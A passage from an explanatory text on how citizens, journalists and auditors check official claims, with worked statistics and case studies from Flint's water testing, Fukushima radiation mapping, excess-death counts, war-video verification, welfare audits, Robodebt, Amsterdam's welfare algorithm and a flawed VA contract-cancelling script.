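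The officials could point to a test required by the federal Lead and Copper Rule, which makes utilities sample the taps of homes at high risk of lead. If more than 10% of the samples contain over 15 parts per billion (ppb), the utility has to warn residents, make the water less corrosive, and possibly replace pipes. Regulators express the result as a *90th percentile*, which is the value nine-tenths of the way up a list sorted from lowest to highest. This number doesn't measure how bad the worst homes are. If 90 homes had 5 ppb and ten had 5,000, the 90th percentile would still be 5.

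Flint needed 100 lead samples in the first half of 2015 but collected only 71. Eight of them, or 11.3%, were over 15 ppb, so the city had exceeded the limit. The state then told the city to drop two of the eight. That left six out of 69, or 8.7%, and the 90th percentile fell to 11 ppb. City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions* could then claim that the city had "never exceeded the action level". Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) calculated that dropping only one high sample would have given a result of 15.5 ppb, still over the limit.

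The state said it removed the 20 ppb sample because it came from a business, and the rule calls for samples from homes. It said it removed the other sample, at 104 ppb the highest in the city, because it came from the home of LeeAnne Walters, which had a water filter. The rule leaves out homes with filters because a filter can make the water look cleaner than it is, so this was an odd reason to discard the highest result. In February, an official at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the state that some high lead results from Flint still had to count towards the 90th percentile, according to emails published by Flint Water Study (2015), a project at Virginia Tech.

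State officials denied dropping the samples on purpose. They may have been confused, because Michigan Public heard two of them explain the calculation wrongly. One, a deputy director, thought it meant throwing out the highest 10% and averaging the rest. Marc Edwards, a water expert at Virginia Tech, thought the choice of homes was a bigger problem than the two dropped samples. The city had not looked for homes with lead pipes, so its test missed the worst of the contamination.

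### What the residents found

In August 2015 Walters and other residents handed out 300 test kits from Edwards's laboratory. The instructions were to leave the water standing for at least six hours, fill a one-litre bottle from the tap, and then fill two smaller bottles after letting the water run. Residents returned 277 kits, of which 268 were usable. *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* (Pieper, Martin and colleagues) reports a 90th-percentile lead level of 26.8 ppb, with 17% of homes over the limit.

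These homes were not a random sample, and people who already distrusted their water may have been more eager to take part. But the sample was also biased in the other direction, because only 12% of the homes were known to have lead service lines (the pipes that connect a house to the main), while the rule requires at least half. When Pieper and colleagues recombined the results so that half the homes had lead lines, the 90th percentile rose to 31.7 ppb.

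Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the residents' result. If exactly 10% of Flint's homes had been over 15 ppb, a random sample of 268 would contain about 27 of them, give or take five. The residents found about 46. The city's sample of 71 homes was much too small to settle the question. At the same 10% rate, it would contain about seven homes over the limit, give or take two or three, so the difference between eight and six, on which the legal result depended, could easily have been luck.

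The state gave way only after blood tests backed up the water samples. In September 2015 Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, compared children's blood tests from before and after the switch. The share of children under five with raised lead levels had doubled, from 2.4% to 4.9%. State officials disputed her figures at first, then found the same pattern in their own records. Flint went back to Detroit's water on 16 October, almost 18 months after leaving it. The blood tests were convincing partly because doctors had ordered them for other reasons, so a mistake in the water sampling could not have caused the rise.

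Residents kept sampling after the switch, and by August 2017 their 90th percentile had fallen to 7.9 ppb and no longer differed from the official result. That agreement is better evidence of recovery than either figure alone, because the same residents had earlier proved the officials wrong. Official figures can still change with the choice of buildings sampled. The state environment department, EGLE (2025), reported a 90th percentile of 3 ppb for the first half of 2025 and 6 ppb for the second, and attributed the rise partly to a larger number of businesses in the sample.

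Anyone can fill a bottle with tap water, but detecting a few parts per billion of lead takes a laboratory, and organising sampling across a city takes weeks. Officials can dispute the results but can't easily stop people from collecting water in their own kitchens.

### Measuring radiation from a car

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, people nearby had very little information about where the radiation was going. The disaster had knocked out most of the local fixed radiation monitors, and the government did not publish its computer forecasts of the plume until 23 March. By then some residents of Namie, a town near the plant, had sheltered for days in a district in the plume's path.

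After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, shops sold out of Geiger counters, so a volunteer group called Safecast built its own. The volunteers combined a detector with a GPS receiver, fixed it to the outside of a car, and logged a reading every five seconds. By late April they were driving through Fukushima prefecture. The project has since collected well over 100 million readings worldwide, and anyone may copy the data, which makes it hard to suppress.

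The detector counts particles and rays as they arrive. For caesium-137, the main long-lived contaminant, about 334 counts a minute correspond to a dose of one microsievert an hour. A count of 100 in a minute therefore means

100 / 334 ≈ 0.30 microsieverts an hour.

Radioactive decay is random, so a count typically varies by about its own square root. A count of 100 over about a minute is uncertain by about 10, or 10%. Five seconds at the same spot would give only about eight counts, with an uncertainty of about three, or more than a third. One reading from a passing car is thus weak evidence, but averaging many readings from the same street reduces the random error.

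In 2017, Mark Coletti and colleagues compared the volunteers' readings with an aerial survey that the US Department of Energy had made over Fukushima soon after the accident. The two sets of readings were highly correlated, and the official ones were generally higher. This may be partly because rain washes fallout off roads, where the volunteers drove, while an aircraft also measures the fields and woods on either side. The comparison was evidence against any suspicion that the survey had understated the radiation. The volunteers mainly added detail, which matters because dose rates can vary a good deal between neighbouring streets.

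A single radiation reading takes about a minute, but mapping a region takes months. Building the kit takes about a day of soldering, and someone has to check it against a source of known strength. Police can also keep volunteers out, as they did from 22 April 2011, when the area within 20 km of the Fukushima Daiichi plant was closed. Checking whether a family's vegetables are safe to eat requires a different instrument from a car-mounted counter.

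### Counting deaths of every kind

During an epidemic, a government can keep the official toll low by testing few people or by attributing deaths to other illnesses. It is harder to hide that somebody has died at all, because the family needs a death certificate to arrange the burial and claim a pension. Statisticians therefore compare all registered deaths with the number expected in normal times:

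excess deaths = registered deaths − expected deaths.

Dividing the result by expected deaths gives a percentage that allows comparison between countries.

In Russia, the state statistics agency Rosstat registered about 1.798 million deaths in 2019, the last year before Covid-19. It registered 2.139 million in 2020 and 2.442 million in 2021. If 2019 was a normal year, the expected number for the two pandemic years was 3.597 million, so

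excess deaths = 4.581 million − 3.597 million = 984,000,

which is 27% above normal. The government's coronavirus task force had reported about 309,000 Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2021, less than a third as many.

The estimate of excess deaths depends on the baseline. Death rates in Russia had been falling before the pandemic, so the 2019 figure may be too high. If 1.77 million deaths a year is a better baseline, the excess rises to about 1.04 million. Changing the baseline in this way shifts the total by tens of thousands, far too little to close a gap of 675,000.

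Not every excess death is a Covid-19 death. The figure includes people who died of heart attacks because hospitals were full, and it is reduced by any road deaths that lockdowns prevented. Part of the gap also came from the task force's narrow definition of a Covid-19 death. Rosstat, another Russian state body, published a count of deaths linked to the virus that was more than twice as high.

Governments sometimes accept such corrections. In May 2021, Peru raised its official Covid-19 death toll from about 69,000 to more than 180,000 after a panel of experts reviewed the country's death records.

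The basic calculation is subtraction, although choosing a good baseline takes some statistical training. The data usually arrives weeks or months late, so this method can't help somebody decide whether to take a crowded train tomorrow, but it can show how far to believe the next official toll. It is the easiest of these methods for a government to block, because the government runs the registry. In 2025 Rosstat stopped publishing its monthly figures for births and deaths. In many poorer countries, families never register a large share of deaths.

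### Working out where and when somebody filmed a video

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Trump denied that the United States was involved. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that the strike was under investigation and that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". Open-source investigators work from material that anyone can get, such as social media videos and commercial satellite images.

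Investigators usually start by working out where a video was filmed, matching fixed features such as a road junction or the corner of a roof with a satellite image. At Minab, several news organisations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school and that other strikes had hit a military base next to it. This did not establish who had fired, so the investigative group Bellingcat compared a video of the Minab attack with earlier footage of an American Tomahawk cruise missile over Tehran, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

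The investigators concluded that the United States was probably responsible. By early April, several news organisations were reporting that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion. Hegseth nevertheless told Congress the investigation was still going on, according to *Blind Spots*, a May 2026 article in the Columbia Journalism Review.

Satellite images also help with the date. If a roof is intact on Friday and has a hole in it on Sunday, something hit it in between. Shadows can narrow this down. At noon, the height of the sun above the horizon is

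90° − latitude + the sun's declination,

where the declination is an angle that runs from −23.4° in December to +23.4° in June. An object's shadow is as long as its height divided by the tangent of the sun's height.

Minab is at about 27° north. On 28 February the sun's declination is about −8°, so the noon sun is 55° above the horizon and a ten-metre pole casts a seven-metre shadow. In late June the noon sun is at about 86°, and the same pole's shadow is about 70 cm long. A noon video with long shadows can't have been filmed during the war of June 2025, but it could come from the middle of October, when the sun is at the same height as in late February. The direction of the shadow gives the time of day if the investigator already knows the place. Free websites do these calculations.

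Many false videos can be exposed by simpler checks. In March an X user posted a video of a huge explosion with the caption "THIS IS TEL AVIV". *These videos don't show US strikes in Iran and counterattacks* (Weyand, 2026) traced it to a 2015 explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, can find such old footage in under a minute, but it finds nothing if the fake is new. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how fact-checkers checked a video that appeared to show the US aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* sinking. They compared the markings on its deck with photographs of the real ship and found that they didn't match. Tuquero also found an X account that had dismissed a genuine photograph of crowds in Tehran as AI-generated.

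Working out where a video was filmed can take minutes if it shows a shop sign, or days if it shows only a hillside. Amateurs can learn to do it, and publishing each step lets others find their mistakes. Governments can obstruct this work. Iran had cut off the internet, and Gulf states detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. Investigators also depend on satellite companies, and that dependence became a serious problem within a week of the attack on Minab.

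### A fake picture of a destroyed radar

Early in the war the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X. They supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian attack destroyed it. The post got more than 950,000 views, and copies in several languages brought the total into the millions.

Fact-checkers identified the base from its layout as a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, not a site in Qatar. The German broadcaster DW, in *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026), matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025. The "after" picture showed a row of cars parked in the same positions, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Taipei Times (2026). The drivers are very unlikely to have all parked in the same places a year later, during a missile attack. The buildings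 had also changed shape. In what seems to be the same pair of images, Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, noticed whole buildings in the second picture that were missing from the first, and Google's detector found the company's watermark.

Comparing the two pictures took more patience than expertise, and anyone could do it because Google Earth is free. But the check depended on having the original, so a forger who started from an unpublished image would have been much harder to catch. Lead Stories exposed another fake picture of the Qatar radar by comparing it with satellite images of the real installation, which looks nothing like the fake.

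The picture was fake, but Iran had attacked both bases. Summers cites a report that two ballistic missiles had hit the base in Qatar, and genuine satellite images showed damage to the one in Bahrain. The Washington Post later found that Iranian strikes had damaged several radar systems in the region.

### Who withheld the real pictures?

Commercial companies delayed and withheld satellite images during the war. The most important was Planet Labs, a California company whose roughly 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day.

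| Date in 2026 | What happened to Planet's images |
|---|---|
| 6 March | A four-day delay for new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 11 March | A delay of 14 days, now also covering all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | No release for an indefinite period, going back to images from about 9 March |
| Early July | Access to Middle East images restored, according to SatNews |
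| Late November | Access only partly restored, according to Militarnyi |

Planet said it delayed the pictures because hostile forces might use them to target soldiers and civilians of the United States and its allies. In March, a spokesperson said that no government had required the delay and that it was "Planet's decision", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, the company told customers that it was complying with a request the US government had made to all satellite image providers, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters.

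Vantor, another large American provider, also limited who could buy images of the region. It said it was following its own long-standing policy and had received no explicit request. Both companies have large government contracts, so even a voluntary request from Washington can be hard to refuse. The US government can also order licensed companies to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as *shutter control*, but it has never formally done so.

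The two accounts differ on how fully Planet later restored access. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) announced in its July headline that access had been restored. In November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarised a New York Times opinion piece that found it only partly restored. According to Euronews' Hungarian report *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026), the limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where images help to assess harm to civilians.

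The security argument is reasonable for short delays. A picture of a parked aircraft or a mobile missile launcher is useful to an attacker for a few hours or days, until the target moves. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem but that he wasn't sure an indefinite one was justified. A longer delay could also make it harder for an attacker to find out whether last month's strike destroyed a building, but Iran had other sources of images, including its own satellites and Chinese companies, and CJR found no evidence that it had used American ones. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Space.com that she thought the policy did more to limit what the American public could understand than to affect the battlefield (*'It probably will start a precedent'*).

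Reporters at the Washington Post worked around the restrictions by checking satellite images that Iran had published of what it claimed was damage to US bases. Iran had reason to exaggerate, so the reporters compared its images with older ones from Planet and blurrier ones from Copernicus, the European Union's free satellite programme. The Iranian images seemed genuine. The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 US military sites, many more than officials had acknowledged. Ten of the structures did not appear in Iran's images.

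Copernicus is a limited substitute because each pixel in its sharpest ordinary images is ten metres across. A school measuring 60 by 40 metres fills 24 pixels, which may be enough to confirm that the building has gone but not to recognise a missile's entry hole. France's Airbus sells much sharper images for a few hundred dollars each, which a newspaper can afford more easily than a family can.

The European Union has delayed some free satellite images as well. In July it decided to delay data on part of the Sea of Oman by 24 hours at the request of the United States, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*. It later withdrew the published decision. In October Bellingcat found similar delays for Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank, dating back to March. A week later the European Commission confirmed that it restricted some images to protect European interests,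 but did not say which areas were affected, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). For the first day after an attack, such a delay can leave reporters with only the two sides' word for what happened.

### What a household can check in a few minutes

The quickest check is still the issuing agency's own page, though any mistake the agency has made will appear there too. Grist recommends official accounts for information in a disaster and notes that the Weather Channel, AccuWeather, Apple and Google all rely on data from the US National Weather Service, so someone who checks all four has mostly consulted one source.

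Instruments can provide a better second check. The US Geological Survey publishes readings from thousands of river gauges, many every 15 minutes. Suppose a river is 1.6 metres below the top of its bank and has risen 20 cm since the last reading 15 minutes ago. At that rate it will reach the top in two hours. A resident can do this calculation without understanding the agency's flood model, and can compare the gauge reading with the river outside. For wildfire smoke, the PurpleAir map shows readings from sensors people have installed at their homes. These sensors tend to read too high in smoke, so the EPA and the US Forest Service publish a map with corrected figures.

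NASA's free fire map, FIRMS, usually shows hot spots within about three hours of a satellite pass. On the night of the Kharg post, a reader could have checked it for a large new cluster on the island. Oil sites often burn off gas, so the reader would have had to compare the map with the week before. Thick cloud can also hide a fire. NASA belongs to the government whose president made the claim, but European satellites detect fires too, and it would be hard to make all the satellites miss a burning oil terminal.

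An outage map made by an outside company may still rely on data from whoever made the claim. PowerOutage.US collects its figures from the electricity companies, so people can use it to see whether a blackout has spread to the next county, but not to check whether a company is hiding one.

Quick checks are better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. A gauge may show a normal level because the flood hasn't reached it yet or has broken it, and the sea can look calm shortly before a tsunami. A household that finds a frightening reading has good reason to leave early, but a reassuring reading rarely justifies ignoring an evacuation order.

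Households can't check some claims in the time available. Lead in water has no colour or taste, and a laboratory takes days to detect it. A family can't check a missile warning before the missile lands, and checking a ministry's count of relief payments requires an audit.

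## How can a claim about who gets what be checked?

Checking a ministry's count of relief payments requires an *audit*, an examination of an organization's records, or of a sample of its cases, by an outsider. Recipients can't do this alone, because each sees only their own case and the ministry holds the records of all the others. A missing payment also gives them nothing to test, unlike tap water, which residents can test for lead themselves.

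Two well-known studies got past these obstacles by finding evidence that the officials in charge of the money had not produced.

### Following school grants in Uganda

In the early 1990s the Ugandan government gave state primary schools a yearly grant for books, chalk and other supplies. The rate was 2,500 shillings for each child in the first four grades and 4,000 for each older child. The central government sent the money to district offices, which were supposed to pass it on. *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) used a survey of 250 schools to find out how much of the money reached them between 1991 and 1995.

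The central government's cheque records showed that it had released nearly all the money, and the districts' books confirmed that they had received it. The districts had no reliable records of what they then gave to each school, so the survey team went to the schools' own books and calculated

share received = grants the school received / grants the school was due.

For example, a school with 300 younger pupils and 100 older ones was due 300 × 2,500 + 100 × 4,000 = 1,150,000 shillings. If it got textbooks and chalk worth 150,000 shillings, it received 13% of its grant, the average across the survey. Most schools got nothing. In the yearly figures, 73% of schools received less than 5% of their grant and only 10% received more than half.

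A school's books could also be false, since a headmaster could have pocketed the money and recorded nothing. Reinikka and Svensson give several reasons to think this was rare. Schools kept the books for their own use and did not send them to officials, and a school's future funding did not depend on what its books showed. Parents paid over 60% of the schools' costs and expected to see accounts. Like the blood tests in Flint, the books were good evidence partly because people had made them for another purpose.

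Most parents and teachers did not know the grant existed, so they didn't miss it. Officials had less freedom with salaries, because teachers knew what they were owed. But a separate clean-up of the payroll found that 20% of teachers' salaries in 1993 were paid in the names of people who did not exist, so no real teacher was owed that money or had reason to complain.

In 1996 the World Bank used budget figures to estimate that the poorest fifth of households got about as much from primary-school spending as the richest fifth. But the survey found that the money that reached schools went mostly to those in better-off communities, which were better able to demand it.

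### Did publicity stop the losses?

After the survey, the government began publishing its monthly transfers to the districts in national newspapers. By 2001 schools were receiving about 80% of their grants, and development experts came to cite this as proof that publicity could greatly reduce corruption at almost no cost. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, accepts that publicity helped but argues that the popular account leaves out most of what happened.

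The case for publicity rests on differences between schools. In a repeat survey, Reinikka and Svensson found that schools with access to newspapers got about 9% more of their entitlement than schools without. Before the campaign, schools with newspaper access had no such advantage. Reinikka and Svensson also found that head teachers closer to a newspaper outlet knew more about the grant's rules and payment dates.

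A gap of that size can't by itself explain a rise from 22% in 1995 to about 80% in 2001. Schools without newspapers may have gained too, since a dishonest official could not be sure which head teachers had read the figures. Reinikka and Svensson once allowed for effects like this and estimated that the campaign explained nearly 75% of the improvement. They later stopped using the figure, and Svensson told Hubbard they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

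Much else changed in those six years. The government stopped sending districts one lump sum for two dozen purposes and instead paid each grant into its own bank account. In 1997 it abolished compulsory school fees, which brought in 2.6 million more pupils. It also doubled the grant for each child. Foreign donors made their funding conditional on proof that the grants were reaching schools.

Hubbard also worked out the losses in shillings. In 1995 schools were due about 8 billion and roughly 6 billion disappeared. In 2001 they were due 38.9 billion and about 7 billion disappeared. After inflation, the missing amount fell by only 12%, while the missing share fell from 78% to 18%. A minister and a critic could therefore each quote a correct figure and give opposite impressions. As Hubbard says, the missing amount would probably have risen a lot without the new safeguards.

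The end of school fees may also have weakened the evidence. Parents who no longer paid had less reason to ask for accounts, and their questions had been a main reason for trusting the schools' books in the first survey. Donors had also required schools to display what they received, so officials were now among the books' readers. These changes are very unlikely to explain most of the rise, but they are a reason to treat the second survey as slightly weaker evidence than the first.

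### Digging up roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) could examine physical roads, which are more solid evidence than account books. He studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel, using about $8,900 of public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In some randomly chosen areas, Olken's team told the villages before work began that government auditors would certainly come.

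To find out what each road had really cost, Olken's own engineers dug ten 40 cm square holes at random points and measured the layers. They collected prices from suppliers and builders in the area and asked workers about their pay. Villagers heard nothing about the engineers until they arrived. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken also built four short test roads, measured everything that went into them, and had engineers estimate the amounts afterwards in the same way.

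In an invented example, a road is 1,000 metres long and 3 metres wide, and holes dug in it show rock 15 cm deep on average, so it contains 450 cubic metres of rock. If a tenth of the rock for the test roads was lost for honest reasons, the village must have bought about 500 cubic metres. If its accounts list 600, then 100 are missing, or about 17% of the amount listed.

In villages that expected no special audit, 27.7% of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where people knew that auditors were coming. If audits made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Including walls and drains made the result a little larger and statistically stronger, while one alternative analysis of the roads alone cut the gap to about five percentage points. The reduction was no bigger in villages that auditors also visited during construction,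 so it seems to have come from the threat of an audit.

Nearly all the inflated claims concerned quantities rather than prices. Quantities are harder to check, because measuring how much gravel is in a road requires digging, while anyone can ask what a truckload costs.

The government's auditors relied more on documents. They found at least one fault in 90% of the villages, usually a missing receipt or a badly kept ledger, which looked suspicious but proved nothing. That may be one reason almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. A village treasurer with a chatbot could now produce a complete set of receipts and minutes in an afternoon, but that would not make the gravel on the road any deeper.

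Olken tested supervision by villagers too. The people in charge of each project had to explain their spending at public meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally issued the invitations. A head with something to hide could fill the room with supporters. When Olken's team sent out hundreds of extra invitations, attendance rose by about 40%. Less wage money went missing, but losses of materials did not change, probably because workers cared more about their own pay than about the depth of the rock. Anonymous comment forms reduced losses only when schoolchildren took them home, which prevented village officials from choosing who got one.

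### How many people does an auditor have to ask?

Most payments leave no road to dig up, so an auditor has to ask the recipients. Suppose an agency says it has paid 98% of the 50,000 households hit by a flood. The auditor picks 200 of them at random, and 170 say they got the money. The best estimate is then 170 / 200 = 85%. A different random 200 would give a slightly different answer, and the usual margin of error is

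1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05,

so the true share is probably between 80% and 90%. The 1.96 sets the level of confidence. Intervals calculated this way contain the true figure about 95 times in 100.

The agency's claim implies that 1,000 households are still waiting, but the estimate from the sample is between 5,000 and 10,000. If the agency were right, about four of the 200 sampled households should have been unpaid. The auditor found 30, and chance does not explain a difference that large.

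The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. A sample of 200 households gives about the same precision in a flooded town as in a country of 5 million households. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews, but an auditor rarely needs much precision to expose a claim this inaccurate.

Some people who were paid will say they weren't, hoping for a second payment, and others won't know that a relative collected the money. Asking to see a bank statement helps with both. People the auditor can't find are a bigger problem. If the auditor had picked 250 households and reached only these 200, the paid share of the 250 could be anywhere from 68%, if none of the missing 50 got the money, to 88%, if all of them did. A report that omits the number of households not reached therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty in its estimate.

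Auditors who check decisions often find no faults at all. If 1% of an agency's decisions were faulty, the chance that 300 random ones would all be correct is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about one in 20. After 300 cases with no fault, then, the fault rate is probably below 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of cases, so 30 faultless cases support only "below 10%".

In a scheme with 500,000 recipients, an error rate below 1% could still mean nearly 5,000 wrong decisions, and they may be concentrated in one place. If a remote district has 2% of the recipients, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if all six cases are correct, the error rate in that district could still be almost 40%, so an auditor who suspects trouble there has to draw a separate sample from it.

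### When the agency picks the cases

This arithmetic works only if the auditor picks the cases. Suppose the flood agency has actually paid 42,500 of the 50,000 households. If it supplies 200 names from its list of completed payments, all 200 people will truthfully say they got the money. Similarly, an agency could hand over 300 faultless files even if its scheme gets one decision in three wrong.

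This can happen without anyone intending it, because staff who are asked for examples tend to pull out complete files, which are easier to explain. The list can also be incomplete. A household that the agency never registered can't appear in any sample drawn from its list. To find such households, an auditor has to visit neighborhoods, for example by knocking on every tenth door in randomly chosen streets and asking who qualified for the grant and who received it.

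An agency can let outsiders verify that the choice was random. It first fixes the full list and publishes a hash of it, a number that changes if anyone alters an entry. A public lottery draw then determines which rows the auditor visits. The agency can't swap names after the draw without changing the hash, and before the draw it can't know whom it would need to pay to pass the audit. It also shouldn't learn the chosen names before the visits, or it might make the missing payments just before the auditor arrives.

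### Debts that people had to disprove

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Recipients had reported their income every fortnight, and the software compared those reports with annual figures from their tax records. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice that no official had checked, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

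The comparison was faulty because it spread annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights while on benefits. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It would then issue a demand for $5,850, even though the person owed nothing.

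Each notice was an official claim about one person. The scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Recipients might therefore have to find payslips several years old to prove the government wrong. In January 2017, when newspapers were full of complaints, the social services minister, Christian Porter, also made a general claim that the process was working incredibly well.

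People could appeal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected the use of averaged income, and that oversight agencies held several inquiries, while the scheme carried on. The tribunal did not publish these rulings. The government could have challenged them at the second tier, where rulings were public, but it accepted each loss. Each successful appeal therefore cancelled one debt, and nobody else learned from it that the method was unlawful.

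A test case in the Federal Court ended this in November 2019, when the government conceded that a debt based on averaging alone was not valid. Uncovering the full story required an inquiry with the power to compel evidence. A royal commission began work in 2022 and obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It found that the social services department had received legal advice against the averaging method in 2014, before the scheme began, and that officials had misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme in 2017. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reported that the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

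Even the number of victims varies by source. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. A statement on the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The larger figure presumably includes people who got a notice but never paid.

An audit of a few dozen cases would have exposed the fault at the start. If only one notice in ten had been wrong, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 4% chance of containing no mistakes. An auditor would have had to get payslips or bank statements for those 30 people, work the scheme had shifted onto the recipients.

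### A fair algorithm in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried much harder to get its software right. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that scored each new welfare application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications for investigation. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It chose a type of model whose scores people can explain, and consulted Deloitte and the city's data protection officer, who both approved.

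Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in an official Dutch list of government algorithms, claims that the model treats groups more equally than staff do, is better at judging which applications need investigating, and therefore spares people unnecessary investigations.

Checking the claim about equality first requires a definition. These are results for an early version of the model, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by a group of investigative journalists:

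| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Applicants who weren't Dutch fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, making one measure equal will generally leave others unequal. Officials can therefore call a model fair while critics call it biased, with both using correct figures.

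The city chose the second measure because it wanted to share the burden of wrongful investigations. It gave the training cases different weights until the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost vanished. When it tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than staff at finding the right cases.

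The figure for women is less certain than it looks. If the model wrongly flagged 12% of 800 men and 14.6% of 800 women, which are plausible numbers, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. But the city had promised an improvement and had no evidence of one. It stopped the pilot in November 2023. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as "out of use" but still contains all three claims in the present tense.

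The city exposed the fault by testing the model on live cases and acting on the result. Outsiders could confirm it because the city gave them the model and its documentation. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals, as Lighthouse Reports describes in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. This compromise is sensible, but it leaves the city in charge of the data used to check its own claim. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have invented the numbers, though the journalists saw no sign that it had. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

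Staff made the final decision on flagged applications, and Dutch law lets people contest a refusal. But an investigation could delay a payment and bring an official to the applicant's home, and the register gives no way to challenge the flag itself. Welfare recipients had a say earlier, through a council of recipients and advocates that advised the city. In March 2022 the council asked officials to drop the experiment, pointing out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some of the facts the model used and went ahead, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

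The system was still unfair after the pilot ended, because caseworkers took over again and the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The city discovered this bias only because it needed something to compare the model with.

### Contracts worth $34 million each

In early 2025 a software engineer at the US Department of Veterans Affairs wrote a script that used a language model to decide which contracts the department could do without. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The script labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them because they did not directly support veterans' care.

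The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list from a source and published its findings that June. The script had given the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often left out the passages that mattered. It had also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who added up the column or noticed the repeated figure would have seen that something was wrong. They could also have looked for the correct values online, where the US government publishes the value of most of its contracts.

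The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should run his code and simply do what it recommended. The department defended its review of contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. The script's label doesn't prove that the script caused that cancellation, because officials may have had other reasons. But veterans had no way to find out, because the list reached the public only through a leak. A company that loses a federal contract can claim its costs and take a dispute to an appeals board, but a patient who might have benefited from the research can't appeal and will probably never hear of the contract.

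### When honest applicants sound like a machine

Money also depends on claims that people who need aid make to those who pay for it. In Sudan, where civil war broke out in 2023, volunteers in more than 700 local groups called Emergency Response Rooms run kitchens, distribute food and support hospitals. They depend on foreign donors, many of whom read English, and a chatbot can help an Arabic speaker write a proposal. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 89 volunteers, 55% of whom said they used generative AI in this work.

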